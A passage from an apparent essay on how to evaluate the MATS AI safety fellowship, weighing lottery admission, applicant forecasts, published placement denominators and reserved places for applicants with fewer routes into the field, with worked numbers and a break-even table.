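The same data could test Kidd's claim that MATS mainly speeds people up. Thomas-Walters suggests measuring how long each person takes to find a first role in the field. If the admitted group led by 20 points after 18 months and by 5 points after three years, most of the early difference would have been acceleration, provided the near misses had caught up without a later fellowship.

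### Choosing borderline fellows by lottery

A lottery would remove the need to assume that applicants who narrowly missed out resemble those who got in. A reader familiar with global health research suggested that MATS fill one round by lottery from among its best applicants, tell everyone in advance, and follow both groups for three to five years. The results could show what kind of effect the fellowship has, as well as its size. For instance, the fellowship might get people more jobs but not better ones, or keep them out of capabilities research.

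Kidd doubted that this would be worthwhile. He expects human-level AI within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters. He also thinks slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. He regards mentors, who are volunteers, as MATS's main clients, and says strong ones are much rarer than strong fellows. Mentors choose whom to work with, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. Results would also come slowly, because the outcomes he cares about most, such as new organisations and leading roles, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear.

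Thomas-Walters answered that the shortage of time is a reason to prefer her own proposal, which randomises nothing and imposes no fellow on any mentor. Her proposal meets most of Kidd's objections, but not the problem of small samples. The reader who had suggested the lottery replied that Kidd had misunderstood its purpose, which was to measure what the program does for people, not to test how well MATS selects them. The reader added that one randomised round would do little harm if the candidates were close in quality.

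Mentors could also keep control of selection under a lottery. A mentor with one place left could name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and MATS could pick one at random. The program would fill just as many places, no mentor would have to take someone they did not want, and mentors with a clear favourite could opt out. But if 50 mentors took part, the study would have only 50 people in each group and could reliably detect only effects of about 26 points or more. Four such rounds would lower that to about 14. Kidd is right that this would be slow, but MATS could run normally in the meantime, and the answer would affect how funders spend money for years afterwards unless AI arrives sooner than he expects.

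Some readers thought it unfair that an excellent applicant might lose a place by chance. Another replied that the ranking among many good applicants is already mostly noise, and that an open lottery might be fairer than pretending the ranking is precise. This reader proposed giving applicants who lost the lottery a certificate stating that they had met the standard. If employers valued the certificate as much as the fellowship, the study would no longer measure the effect of the credential, and any remaining difference between the two groups would come from the mentoring, research experience and contacts. That would help settle whether a cheaper screening service could replace part of the program.

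Kidd suggested some faster alternatives, including having a panel of experts judge fellows' research at the end of the program. A panel could report within weeks, but rejected applicants would have no fellowship project to submit, so the experts would need comparable work from both groups. Even then, the panel would assess research quality but not whether anyone stayed in the field.

### What a program can do without a comparison group

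Programs could learn more about their baseline by asking applicants, when they apply, which other jobs and fellowships they have applied for, whether they have any offers, what they will do if rejected, and how likely they think they are to be working on AI safety in 18 months without the program. The answers would also test Kidd's argument that the best fellows would have gone elsewhere if they had anywhere better to go.

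Applicants will be tempted to exaggerate their commitment if the people choosing among them can see their answers. A program could collect the answers on a separate form and keep it sealed until it had made its decisions.

Forecasts would be more useful still if the program followed up with rejected applicants to check how accurate theirs were. Suppose 100 admitted people forecast, on average, a 60% chance of entering the field without the program, and 80 of them enter. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points. If rejected applicants' forecasts were 10 points too high on average, and admitted people's were too high by the same amount, the baseline falls to 50% and the estimated effect rises to 30 points. Even uncorrected forecasts would be better than asking alumni years later to imagine a different career.

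Publishing the denominators behind a placement rate is easier, and Coefficient Giving could require them from every program it funds as a condition of its grants.

In the 1980s, the government gave job-training centers an incentive to improve short-term performance measures, but those measures had almost no relation to how much trainees gained. One reader of the audit advised talent programs to do much the same. The reader was sure the programs work and thought that, instead of spending time on evaluation, they should pick a short-term measure and hire a talented manager with an incentive to improve it.

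### Reserving places for people with fewer other routes

A program could also increase its effect by reserving some places for applicants who meet its standard for research skill but seem unlikely to enter the field otherwise, because they have no contacts in it, no other offers, or only a recent interest in the subject.

In the first example, 80 of the 100 alumni were in the field, and 65 would have been there anyway. The alternative group had a placement rate of 50% and a baseline of 10%. Giving 20 of the 100 places to people like those in the alternative group would lower the placement rate from 80% to 74% but raise the number of people the program adds to the field from 15 to 20.

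The drawback is that these people may do weaker work or leave sooner. Of the 20 fellows in reserved places, 10 would end up outside the field, compared with 4 of the people they replaced, so mentors would spend more time on people who leave. Some might take their new skills into capabilities research, which MATS's emphasis on commitment is supposed to prevent. The program would also lose the chance to speed up 13 people who would have entered the field anyway. The table compares what the 20 places produce, assuming that the program speeds up each such person by one year.

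| Years for which extra work matters | Person-years from 20 usual fellows | Person-years from 20 reserved fellows | Value a reserved fellow's year must have to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 18 | 106% of a usual fellow's |
| 5 | 28 | 42 | 67% |
| 10 | 43 | 82 | 52% |

If only two useful years remain, the reserved places would be slightly worse even if both groups did equally good work. If five remain, the reserved places would be better unless those fellows' work was less than two-thirds as valuable. Someone who expects AI to replace human researchers very soon, or who thinks a few exceptional people do most of the good, could reasonably argue for giving every place to the strongest applicants.

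Kidd prefers to recruit widely at the start and select strictly later. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argues that outreach is critical because most smart people are outside the AI safety world, while MATS and ARENA, a technical training program, can keep their standards high. A place on an introductory course costs far less than a fellowship, so admitting someone who leaves is less of a risk. But someone who finishes the course with good skills and no contacts may struggle to get into a fellowship whose mentors favour people with referees in the field. A few reserved places would help most at the fellowship stage.

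If applicants knew about the reserved places, some would hide their contacts or other offers to qualify. Advertising in university departments and companies where few people have heard of AI safety programs would be harder to exploit than a question on the application form. Staff might also misjudge who needs the help, as caseworkers often did in job training. A program with more qualified candidates than reserved places could choose among them by lottery, and later check whether those who missed out entered the field anyway.
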